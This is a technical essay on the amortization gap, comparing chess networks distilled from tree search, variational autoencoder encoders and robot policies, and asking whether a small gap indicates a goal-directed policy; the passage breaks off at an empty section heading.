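# The amortization gap as a measure of how goal-directed a trained policy is

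## Explicit optimizers, trained policies and the question between them

The amortization gap is the performance lost when a trained network's direct answers replace a procedure that works out each case afresh. Chess gives a clear example. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches many thousands of possible continuations, scores the positions at the end of them and picks the move with the best prospects. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16 label the positions from 10 million online games and trained neural networks on the labels. One version learned only which move Stockfish preferred in each position. Given a new board, it produces a move in a single pass through the network, without searching.

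That network may be trying to win, or it may be repeating what winning play looked like. The two look much alike in ordinary games but could lead to different behavior in new situations. A system that pursues an objective should find new means to it when the old ones fail, while one that repeats old answers may keep using them after they stop working. The amortization gap measures one part of this question, which is how much worse the network does than the search it learned from. It is not obvious that a network with a tiny gap maximizes whatever the search maximizes.

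### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has standard terms for all this. A state is the situation in which a decision falls, such as a chess position with White to move. An action is one of the choices open there, in this case a legal move. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Rewards arrive along the way, and the return from time t is their sum, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

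G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when policy π chooses every action from then on. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that picking the policy with the highest expected return is a case of maximizing expected utility.

For chess, one can set the reward at 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, given at the end of the game. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the value of a position is then the expected score, and a forced mate is worth 1 however many moves it takes. With γ = 0.99, faster wins are worth more, so a forced mate in three moves is worth about 0.970 and a forced mate in five about 0.951.

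That tie caused trouble for Ruoss and colleagues. Their main networks estimate the winning chance that Stockfish would give each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, but the researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. In one game against a human, a small network of this kind chose a mate in five over a mate in three. A single choice like this is harmless, but the network has no record of its past moves, so it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and it occasionally drew or lost a game that it had almost won. To address this, the researchers used Stockfish whenever the network estimated a winning chance above 99% for all of its top five moves.

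A perfect maximizer of the recorded labels would have dithered in the same way if it chose afresh at each move among moves with equal labels, so the lapse doesn't prove that the network was never trying to win. The lapse fits a system that pursues a slightly wrong objective about as well as it fits one that copies coarse labels.

### Searching for a move

An explicit optimizer is a procedure that, for each new case, compares options by an objective and picks the best it finds. Tree search is the main example. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking just two moves ahead for each side already means some 1.5 million sequences, and a search has to be choosy. Stockfish prunes its tree by an older method. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo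 Tree Search*, describe in its classic form as four steps, repeated many times:

1. Selection. The program walks down from the current position through the part of the tree it has already stored, taking at each point the action with the highest Q(s,a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the average result of action a so far, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s,a) counts the times the action was tried, and C is a constant, often √2 to begin with.
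2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of the stored tree, it adds at least one new position.
3. Simulation. From there it plays random moves until the game ends.
4. Backpropagation. It carries the result back up the path and updates the averages and counts.

The formula in the selection step balances moves that have done well against moves with few trials. Suppose that after 100 visits one move has an average of 0.60 from 80 tries and another has 0.50 from 20. With C = √2, the formula gives them scores of about 0.94 and 1.18, so the program tries the second move next despite its lower average. The program can stop at any time and play the move with the best average so far, and more iterations make that average more reliable. The basic method needs only the rules of the game. AlphaZero replaces the random playout with a network's estimate of the position's value.

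### Copying a search

Distillation is training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from more than the teacher's best move. For example, Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on AlphaZero's methods, trains its policy network to match the share of visits that tree search gave to each move. The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. This is the average, over choices drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of that distribution's probability to the other's. It is zero only when the two are identical.

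*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks, using a single pass and no search, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that copying a search well is a different aim from playing well without one. Visit counts are a noisy proxy for which move wins most often when no search will follow. For example, a sacrifice may be correct only if the player will calculate the next six moves. The training games also came from a player with search, and a weaker player without it reaches different positions. A network could therefore win more games while departing further from the search's choices.

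Ratings put such differences on a scale. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, their largest network rated 2299 and the Stockfish setting that had labelled its data rated 2711. That 412-point difference gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.91. An Elo gap is meaningful only if both ratings come from the same pool of players, because ratings depend on the pool. The same network, for example, reached 2895 in fast online games against humans.

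### Direct and amortized optimization

These chess programs illustrate a general distinction that Beren Millidge drew in the post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer computes an answer to each new problem on the spot, as a tree search does. An amortized optimizer applies a function from problems to solutions that it has already learned. The term "amortized" comes from bookkeeping and fits because collecting solutions and training on them takes a lot of work, which is spread over every later use. Millidge also counts networks that learn from reward without any recorded solutions as amortized optimizers, since the reward shapes the policy in training and plays no part when the policy acts.

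A commenter on the post offered a notation for the distinction. For a problem x, a direct optimizer returns the answer y that minimizes a loss L(y). An amortized optimizer returns f_φ(x), where training chose the parameters φ to minimize the average of L(y, f_φ(x)) over a dataset of problems x and solutions y. The first loss measures how good an answer is, while the second measures how closely an answer matches the solution in the dataset. The original objective therefore affects the amortized optimizer's training only through whoever or whatever produced those solutions.

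On Millidge's account, as computing power grows without limit, the direct optimizer therefore reaches the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one reaches the best possible model of its data. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the problem of aligning AI with human values. No such book is in the training data, so a better model of that data yields a better imitation of present-day people guessing at what the book would say.

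Millidge concludes from the same contrast that amortized agents are probably much safer overall. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways completely unlike anything it did before, and its designers can shape little except its objective. An amortized system's behaviour should stay near its training data, which designers can shape along with the reward. Sudden leaps in ability from little data also seem less likely.

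One commenter objected that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so that description alone doesn't show that a system is benign. Another asked why the dataset should stay fixed if computation is unlimited, since the extra computation could be used to generate more data. A network trained on everything a search might discover would learn the unwanted solutions too. The second objection seems right for AlphaZero and similar systems, which generate their training data through their own search. The two limits may be close together for these systems, and Millidge's argument is stronger where the data come from a fixed human record.

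Real systems mostly combine the approaches. Search works poorly when each state offers a vast number of actions or when chance and hidden information make the future hard to predict, while a network takes little compute to run but is only as good as its generalization. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go, a learned policy suggests which moves to examine, and a learned value function evaluates positions so that the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end. Planning can also help train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* describes planning in the background, where a program uses its model of the world to generate imaginary experience and trains a fast policy on it, because planning at the moment of decision is slow. Millidge notes that people also do both, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks and deliberating over hard new ones. He expects advanced AI to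 be a mostly amortized hybrid, but says he is highly uncertain.

If most systems are hybrids, a division into two categories may be wrong. DragonGod's 2023 post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* endorses the distinction but prefers to treat direct and amortized optimization as the ends of a spectrum. Chess programs support this view. The main networks of Ruoss and colleagues compare every legal move and take the best, which is explicit optimization one move deep, but the scores they compare are amortized. With tree search, the user can change a program's position on the spectrum by changing the amount of search. One network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates 1,658 when its policy plays alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, and the last tenfold increase in search adds only 137 points. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much search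 the comparison allows.

In the comments on DragonGod's post, one participant asked where amortized optimization falls between a full maximizer and a milder one. The reply was that it belongs on a different dimension. A spectrum based on whether a system computes each answer afresh therefore doesn't necessarily measure how hard the system maximizes.

### Two readings of a small gap

Under what might be called the goal reading, a small gap shows that a policy in effect maximizes the objective. This reading judges the policy by the results of its actions, however little computation it uses to choose them. A commenter on DragonGod's post came close to this view in calling amortization "just one tool in the toolbox of actual optimization". The chess evidence gives the view some support, because memorization cannot explain the play. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of 10,000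 puzzles, though only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. A policy that keeps finding winning moves in positions it was not trained on has learned something general about winning.

On the skill reading, the gap measures ability or the quality of the copying, not goals. Another participant in the same discussion held that an amortized policy may look like a direct optimizer on its training distribution and then diverge from it arbitrarily far elsewhere. For example, someone could write down the best move for every position in noughts and crosses, and playing from that table would show no gap. If the rules changed so that three in a row loses, a search given the new rule would switch at once, but the table would keep making lines. Large gaps are also a problem for the goal reading, since they do not show that a goal is missing. A child who has recently learned chess may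 badly want to win and still lose to nearly everyone.

A defender of the goal reading can answer that the claim was never about noughts and crosses with the rules reversed. The table is unbeatable at the game it was written for, and an opponent should expect it to play to win. The disagreement is partly about whether "goal-directed" describes only behaviour over a stated range of cases or also behaviour when the cases or the objective change. It is also partly factual, because a network trained on millions of varied positions may work more like the table or more like the search, and may even contain its own optimizer. No published work appears to explicitly propose the amortization gap as an index of goal-directedness, so both readings have to rely on arguments and experiments made for other purposes.

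## The amortization gap in statistical inference

The amortization gap got its name and exact definition in Bayesian statistics, in work on inferring hidden causes from data. A doctor with a test result, for example, wants the probability of each disease given that result, which statisticians call the posterior. Standard algorithms compute every posterior from scratch, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, called such algorithms "memoryless" and argued that people don't reason this way. They used "amortized inference" for the alternative, in which earlier inferences help answer new questions. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had already described a version for computers.

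In Gershman and Goodman's first experiment, 146 people judged whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given what other officers had done. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. People's answers to the easier question helped to predict their answers to the harder one if they met the easier question first (a correlation of 0.28), but not if they met it last. In a second experiment, reusing an earlier answer also made people faster. However, someone who gets the easier question wrong may carry the error into the harder one.

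### One network for many posteriors

The best-known case in machine learning is the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate data such as images. It draws a short list of hidden numbers z from a simple distribution p(z), called the prior, and a network called the decoder turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). Training the decoder requires an estimate of the posterior p(z|x), which describes how probable each z is given a training image x. Computing the posterior exactly would require integrating over every possible z.

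Variational inference turns this into an optimization problem. It picks a manageable family of distributions and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual family is the factorized Gaussian, which gives each hidden number its own bell curve, independent of the others, so that a mean and a variance per number describe q completely. The quantity to maximize is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

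L[q] = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z)]

Since p(x,z) = p(x)·p(z|x), this is the same as

L[q] = log p(x) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)).

The KL divergence is never negative, so L[q] can't exceed log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the model. When the model is fixed, raising L[q] is the same as moving q closer to the posterior.

Gradient ascent can do this by adjusting the means and variances in many small steps, starting over for each image. A variational autoencoder instead trains a second network, the encoder, to map any image straight to its means and variances. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, plotted L for a single handwritten digit, using a model with two hidden numbers. The encoder landed fairly near the peak in one pass, while gradient ascent took many steps but reached a higher L.

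In Millidge's terms, gradient ascent is a direct optimizer here and the encoder is an amortized one. Unlike the chess networks that learned from Stockfish's labels, the encoder learns by maximizing L itself, so it needs no solved cases.

### Two sources of loss

An encoder's answer can fall short of the true posterior because the encoder chose badly within the family, or because the family contains nothing better. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the two. Let q be the encoder's answer for an image x, and q* the best member of the family for that same image. Adding and subtracting L[q*] gives

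log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The approximation gap is log p(x) − L[q*], which equals the KL divergence from q* to the posterior. If the posterior has two separate peaks, for example, no single Gaussian fits it well, and a better encoder won't reduce the gap. The amortization gap is L[q*] − L[q], the loss from using the encoder's output instead of searching the same family for the best distribution.

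To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, froze it, and then ran the search that the encoder normally replaces. For each image, they started q at the prior and adjusted its mean and variance by gradient steps. They checked progress every 100 steps and stopped after ten checks without improvement. This took so much computation that they used only 1,000 images from each of two datasets and 100 from a third. They estimated log p(x) as the larger of two lower bounds, so the approximation gaps may be slightly too small. The amortization gap doesn't depend on log p(x), but stopping the search too early would understate the gap.

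The results for the factorized Gaussian are in nats, the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms. A difference of one nat means one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified color photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

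Some of the increase comes from image size, because a 3-bit CIFAR image has 3,072 binary values and an MNIST image has 784. But even per binary value, the amortization gap is about seven times as large on CIFAR as on MNIST. Harder data seem to increase the error from the encoder more than the error from the choice of variational family.

The amortization gap also depends on the reference, which is the best approximation in the chosen family. When Cremer and colleagues trained the CIFAR model with a much more flexible family, the approximation gap fell to 1.60 nats and the amortization gap rose to 42.12. A more flexible family can improve the best approximation but leave the encoder further from it.

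Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per hidden layer cut the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. In another experiment, the researchers kept one trained MNIST decoder and fitted new encoders to it. An encoder with no hidden layers, which can only compute a linear function of the image, had an amortization gap of 43.22 nats. Keeping the decoder fixed also kept the objective for each image fixed, so this large gap reflects an encoder too simple to compute good answers, as the skill reading would predict.

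### When the gap can be zero

A larger encoder helps only if some function maps its input to the best answer. No such function exists if two data points are identical but their best answers differ. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) worked out when the function exists for families that treat each hidden variable independently. They proved that it does in "simple hierarchical models", where each data point has its own hidden variable and everything else is shared, but there is no general guarantee outside that class.

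One of their examples has data x_n = θ + τ·z_n + noise, where θ is an unknown shared by all the points and the noise has variance σ². The best estimate of z_n is

τ/(σ² + τ²) · (x_n − x̄),

where x̄ is the average of the data. That is a straight line in x_n, and the best variance is the same for every point. Three learned numbers (a slope, an intercept and a variance) therefore close the gap for any number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the amortized method matched the separate optimization in about a tenth of the time.

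Like the noughts-and-crosses table, this straight line has a gap of zero, yet it is hard to see it as pursuing a goal. Someone who treats a small gap as a sign of goal-directedness could require that the problem also be hard, but then the measure would depend on difficulty as well as the gap.

In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state depends on the one before it, and every observation affects every hidden state to a different degree. Margossian and Blei proved that for some such models, no function of only part of the data gives all the best answers, so a network that receives only part of the data cannot fully close the gap, however large it is. In a simpler time series, where each hidden variable depends on the previous observation, a network with hidden layers of 4 units closed the gap when it received the current and previous observations, while a network with layers of 20 units that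 received only the current observation did not.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) shows how quickly this kind of loss shrinks with more data, for networks that predict a whole curve from n known points. The networks first average features of the points, but the correct uncertainty depends on the average of the squared features, which the plain average doesn't determine. In a one-dimensional case, this part of the amortization gap approaches 1/(8n) nats, or about 0.00125 nats for 100 points. Averaging products of features instead makes this part shrink in proportion to 1/n².

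Training one network to do inference for many related models can also reduce accuracy. With the same amount of simulated training data, *CogFormer* (2026) reports errors for such a network within about 15% of those of single-model networks. It also reports a detectable gap in how well the network captures relations between parameters, though more simulations reduce that gap.

Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, use "amortization gap" only for the loss that remains at the encoder's best possible setting, and count the loss from incomplete training as a separate optimization gap. The 2018 measurements include both, so a nonzero result from that method could be due to missing information, too small a network or too little training.

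### A model that adapts to its encoder

So far the problem has mostly stayed fixed while the encoder varied. In ordinary training, the encoder and decoder learn together, and both maximize the average of

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

The encoder can raise this by moving q closer to the posterior. The decoder can raise it by changing the posterior until q fits.

A small model from Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, shows how far this can go. The data x have mean 0 and variance 1. The model draws z from a standard Gaussian and sets x = a·z plus noise of variance 0.1, so the correct value of a is √0.9, about 0.95. The encoder sees nothing at all and has to give the same Gaussian for every x. Bayer and colleagues point out that maximizing the ELBO doesn't then lead to the correct model. The calculation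 is short:

- At a = √0.9 the model fits the data, with an average log-probability of −1.42 nats. The best shared answer loses another 4.50 nats, so the average of L is −5.92.
- At a = 0 the hidden number has no effect on x. The posterior is the prior for every x, the encoder's constant answer is exactly right, and the loss is zero. But the model now expects a variance of 0.1 in data whose variance is 1, and its average log-probability is −4.77.

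Training leads to a = 0 because −4.77 is higher than −5.92. This removes the gap but makes the model useless. Bayer and colleagues call the loss from missing inputs a conditioning gap and treat it as a separate cause, but the subtraction L[q*] − L[q] would include it.

Cremer and colleagues found milder adaptation in real networks. The best factorized Gaussian lost 1.43 nats on an MNIST model trained with the factorized Gaussian family and 24.60 nats on one trained with the more flexible family. Each decoder had apparently learned posteriors that suited the family it was trained with.

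Another of their comparisons shows that a model with a smaller amortization gap can be worse overall. They normally phased in one term of the objective gradually, a common aid to training. Without this step, the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST was 3.05 nats instead of 4.22, and the approximation gap was 1.29 instead of 3.06, but the estimated log p(x) was about 5 nats worse.

Most of this evidence concerns adaptation to the variational family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to the encoder. The KL term penalizes any model whose posteriors the encoder can't produce, so a limited encoder pushes the decoder towards posteriors that are easy to compute. Rohleff and Schropp bounded the resulting distortion for models used in drug development. Their bound grows with the square root of the combined amortization and optimization gaps. They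 also proved that the distortion can be avoided if the encoder only proposes values of z and the algorithm reweights them by their probability under the model. The result then approaches a stationary point of the true likelihood as the number of samples grows, however badly the encoder is trained.

A measure of goal-directedness would have the same weakness wherever a system learns its objective together with its answers. For example, a value function learned alongside a policy might change to fit that policy, whereas the rules of chess are fixed.

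### The gap on new data

The 2018 table describes images from the training set. Cremer and colleagues tracked both gaps on training and held-out Fashion-MNIST images. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder did. The larger encoder had looked better on training images, but on held-out images it gave a clearly worse L than a smaller encoder with a flexible family, although the two models had similar log p(x).

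Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, named this loss the amortized inference generalization gap. They defined it as how much an encoder loses on new images when it already gives the best answer for every training image, so that its ordinary amortization gap is zero. To estimate it, they froze an MNIST decoder and trained the encoder further on the test images. This removed nearly all of the overfitting, so almost all of the deterioration on test images had come from the encoder rather than the decoder.

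To fix this, they trained the encoder on an equal mix of real images and images generated by the model. On MNIST digits, this reduced the average compressed size from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per pixel with no extra computation per image. The original encoder could also reach 0.179, but it needed seven gradient steps per image and took more than twice as long.

Shu and colleagues got a similar benefit by making the encoder less precise. Adding noise to its input during training makes it give similar outputs for similar images. On MNIST test images, the total inference gap (approximation plus amortization) fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats, and log p(x) improved slightly. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the gap rose from 12.03 to 12.56 nats, yet log p(x) improved by about one nat. On new data as well, then, a model can improve while its gap widens.

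All these test images came from the same source as the training images. For data less like the training images, there is even less assurance that the approximation is accurate. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which trains a network on simulated pairs of datasets, describes its approximation as valid only over the range of cases that the simulator covers.

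## Defining the gap for a policy

An encoder handles one image at a time, and the objective L scores each of its answers. Defining an amortization gap for a policy requires a similar score for each state. One way to get this score is to treat control as inference, which means assuming that an episode turned out well and inferring which actions probably led to that. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach and measures the resulting gap in networks that control simulated robots.

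### Control as inference

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and R(τ) is its return. The method adds an imaginary observation O, called optimality, whose probability grows with the return:

p(O = 1 | τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/α)

The temperature α sets how strongly return affects the probability that a trajectory counts as optimal. One extra point of return multiplies that probability by about 2.7 when α = 1 and by about 22,000 when α = 0.1.

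O takes the place of the image here, and the trajectory takes the place of the hidden numbers. Exact inference would mean averaging over every possible trajectory, so variational inference again maximizes a lower bound instead. After multiplication by α, the bound is

J(π) = E_π[R(τ)] − α·KL(π(τ) ‖ p(τ)).

The first term is the ordinary expected return. The second is a penalty for departing from a prior policy, a default way of acting that generates p(τ). Marino and colleagues used a uniform prior in their experiments, so the penalty simply favours randomness. For a single state, the objective becomes

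J(π, s) = E_π[Q(s,a)] − α·KL(π(a|s) ‖ p(a|s)),

where Q(s,a) is the expected future payoff of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With no limits on the form of the policy, the best choice is π*(a|s) = p(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/α)/Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π, s) = α·log Z(s) − α·KL(π ‖ π*).

This is the identity for L from variational inference, multiplied by α, with π* in the role of the posterior.

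A policy network for a robot does the job of the encoder. An explicit optimizer would adjust the mean and variance of each motor command separately in every state until J stopped rising. The network outputs those numbers in one pass. If π_φ is the network's policy and π̂ is the best policy of the same form, then

J(π_φ) ≤ J(π̂),

and Marino and colleagues define the amortization gap as the difference between the two sides. The approximation gap is what π̂ itself loses to π*. Two separate peaks cause such a loss here too, for example when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

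This gap concerns one decision at a time, because Q is defined with the policy unchanged from the next state onward. Even so, a policy with no gap in any state is optimal for J if the Q-values are exact and the policy's form is unrestricted. This supports the goal reading only if someone can check every state and knows the true Q-values.

### Gaps in simulated robots

Marino and colleagues had neither. They used standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move forward, and their Q-values came from networks trained alongside the policy. To estimate the gap, they took 100 states the trained policy had visited, ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on the mean and variance from the policy network's output, and measured the rise in J. They started from that output because the learned Q-values are usually accurate only near the current policy.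 This local search could miss a much better action far away, so the estimate may be too low.

They also built a policy network with a smaller gap, using an idea that Marino and colleagues had tried on image models in 2018. The network starts from a standard guess, receives the state and the gradient of J at that guess, and outputs a better guess. It normally does this five times per decision. Two conventional optimizers needed over ten times as many iterations to reach a comparable J. The iterative network had a lower average gap than the one-pass network in every environment, and five more iterations after training reduced its gap further. But each agent learned its own Q-values, so the two gaps are losses in different objectives.

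Extra optimization during testing had surprisingly little effect on performance. Marino and colleagues gave the one-pass network 50 extra steps of gradient ascent at every decision, and its returns did not noticeably change. Five extra iterations slightly lowered the iterative network's returns on two tasks, even though they raised the estimated J. The extra optimization probably exploited errors in the learned Q-values.

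Closing the gap helped more during training, where the iterative network matched or beat the one-pass network on every task. Better optimization led the agent to the states and actions with the highest estimated value, where new data could correct the estimates. Part of the advantage also came from the iterative network's ability to find several good actions by searching from different starting points. A one-pass network with a more flexible distribution, which could also have several peaks, caught up on two tasks but not on a third.

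### Three reference points

Marino and colleagues compared the network with the best policy of the same form. Chess researchers more often compare it with a search, and a philosopher asking about maximization might prefer the true optimum. Let V* be the return of perfect play, V_S the return of a search with a fixed budget, and V_F the return from using, in every state, the best action distribution that the network's output format can express. If V_π is the network's own return, its total regret V* − V_π splits in two ways:

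V* − V_π = (V* − V_F) + (V_F − V_π)

V* − V_π = (V* − V_S) + (V_S − V_π)

The upper line is the approximation gap plus the amortization gap, now in terms of return. The lower line is the search's regret plus the network's shortfall against the search. Suppose perfect play earns 1.00, the best expressible policy 0.97, the search 0.90 and the network 0.88. The network's total regret is then 0.12. It falls 0.09 short of the best policy it could express but only 0.02 short of the search.

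A chess network gives every legal move its own probability, so its output format can always express perfect play. V_F therefore equals V*, and all of the regret is amortization gap. A single set of weights may still be unable to find the best move in every position, so the gap, as with encoders, includes losses from a network that is too small as well as losses from incomplete training.

Perfect play in chess is generally known only for positions with few pieces, where databases called tablebases list the outcome of every move. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endgames in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They counted a mistake whenever a move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a strong network, rated 3062 in games against other versions of itself, and a weak one from early in training, rated 1717.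 Each network played both without search and with a search of 400 simulations per move.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network with search | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |

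In the queen endgame, the strong network without search makes 4,011 mistakes, measured against perfect play. That is 3,965 more than it makes with search, but only 261 more than the weak network makes with search. In the pawn endgame, the strong network without search makes half as many mistakes as the weak network with search, so its gap relative to that reference is negative. A gap of zero therefore means only that a policy does as well as its reference, which may itself be poor.

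### Searches too small to disagree

A search can even be so small that the gap is zero by construction. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the rule that the program uses to choose which move to explore next. It picks the move with the highest

Q + c·P·√N_total/(1 + N),

where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, N is the number of visits to it, N_total is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c is a constant. After the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

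With a budget of one node, the program evaluates the current position and stops. It hasn't visited any of the moves, and they all have the same provisional Q, so it plays the move with the highest P, which is the network's top move. This holds for any network, including one with random weights. Maia Chess, a project whose networks imitate human players, uses this setting to turn search off. A second node doesn't change the move played, because the visit goes to the move with the highest P and makes it the most visited. The choice can change only from the third node on.

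The network's influence then fades gradually. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, a 2020 paper from researchers at DeepMind and Columbia University, proves that the visit shares in an AlphaZero-style search approximate the distribution y that maximizes

Σ_a q(a)·y(a) − λ_N·KL(π_θ ‖ y), with λ_N = c·√N/(|A| + N).

Here q(a) is the search's estimate of each move's value, π_θ is the network's policy, |A| is the number of legal moves and N is now the total number of simulations. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* thus gives the search almost the same objective as J, but with the two distributions swapped in the KL term. In a position with 35 legal moves, the weight λ_N falls from 0.074c after 100 simulations to 0.010c after 10,000. A short search stays close to the network's policy partly because its objective penalizes differing from it.

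### Value gap, agreement gap and gap index

Even with a fixed reference, there are several ways to measure the distance to it. The value gap is the reference optimizer's expected return minus the policy's. The agreement gap is how often the policy chooses differently from the optimizer, or the divergence between their action distributions, regardless of what the differences cost. The gap index puts the value gap on a common scale:

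gap index = (V_π − V_random)/(V_ref − V_random),

where V_ref is the reference optimizer's return and V_random is the return from choosing actions at random. An index of 1 means that the policy does as well as the reference, and an index of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Suppose a state offers three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the optimizer always picks the best. Policy A picks the first two actions equally often. Policy B picks the first with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.1. On average, A earns 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and B earns 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Choosing uniformly at random earns 1.9/3, or about 0.633.

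| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the optimizer | 50% | 90% |
| Expected return | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Value gap | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gap index | 0.86 | 0.73 |

B looks closer to the optimizer on agreement, but A looks closer on value. B still looks closer on agreement if we use KL divergence instead of a simple count, since the divergence from the optimizer's choices is 0.69 nats for A and 0.11 for B. The divergence depends only on how much probability each policy gives to the best action, not on whether the rest goes to an action that is nearly as good or to a worthless one.

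The value gap is the better measure under the goal reading, which judges a policy by its results. Policy A behaves like a system that pursues the reward but barely distinguishes 1.0 from 0.9. Policy B copies the optimizer more closely, but it gets no reward one time in ten. The agreement gap is still useful for measuring how well a student learned from its teacher.

A gap in the regularized objective J can show how well a system maximizes reward only if α is small enough, because J also rewards randomness. With a uniform prior and α = 0.1, the highest possible J in this state is 0.921. The coin-flipping policy A scores 0.909, so its gap is 0.012. A policy that always plays the best action maximizes reward perfectly but scores only 0.890, so its gap is larger, at 0.031.

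Doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the index, so it is easier to compare across tasks than a raw value gap. Its weakness is that it depends on how bad the alternatives are. If the state offered seven more worthless actions, random choice would earn only 0.19, and the index would rise to 0.94 for A and 0.88 for B, although neither policy had changed. In a game where random moves lose almost at once, even a mediocre policy could have a high index.

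### When the value function shares the policy's errors

All these measures require knowing the actions' true values. Suppose a learned value function correctly rates two of the three actions at 1.0 and 0.9 but rates the worthless one at 1.2. A policy that always plays the worthless action would then have a measured gap of zero, although its true value gap is 1.0. Policy A, which nearly maximizes the true reward, would have a measured gap of 0.25.

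Training can create this kind of error when the value function and the policy learn together, much as a decoder can adapt to its encoder. The policy moves towards actions that the value function overrates, and those overestimates then enter the targets for the next round of value learning. Marino and colleagues checked their Q-networks against simulated outcomes from 100 state–action pairs and found that the stronger iterative optimizer produced more overestimation than the one-pass network. They trained on the average of two Q-networks' estimates minus β times the standard deviation between them, and raised β from the usual 1 to 2.5 on most tasks. This reduced the bias, but the gap estimates still relied on learned values.

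A tree search can have the same problem, because it uses the value network to evaluate the positions it reaches. In one endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, White has a king and pawn against a king and rook, and can choose from three king moves, two that win and one that draws. The policy network gave the drawing move the highest probability, 32%. The value network also gave that move its highest score, 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a certain win, while the winning moves scored 0.85 and 0.39. A search of 1,600 simulations chose the draw too, so it agreed with the policy network even though both missed the win. The program found a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations.

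In another position from the same tests, the policy network preferred a drawing move but the value network rated the winning one higher, and search corrected the mistake after a few simulations. This was the more common pattern, and search removed more than 97% of the strong network's mistakes in each of the three endgames in the table. Shared errors are therefore a risk to check for, but they don't make every measured gap untrustworthy. A tablebase or the real returns from playing the episodes out can reveal these errors.

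### From single decisions to whole episodes

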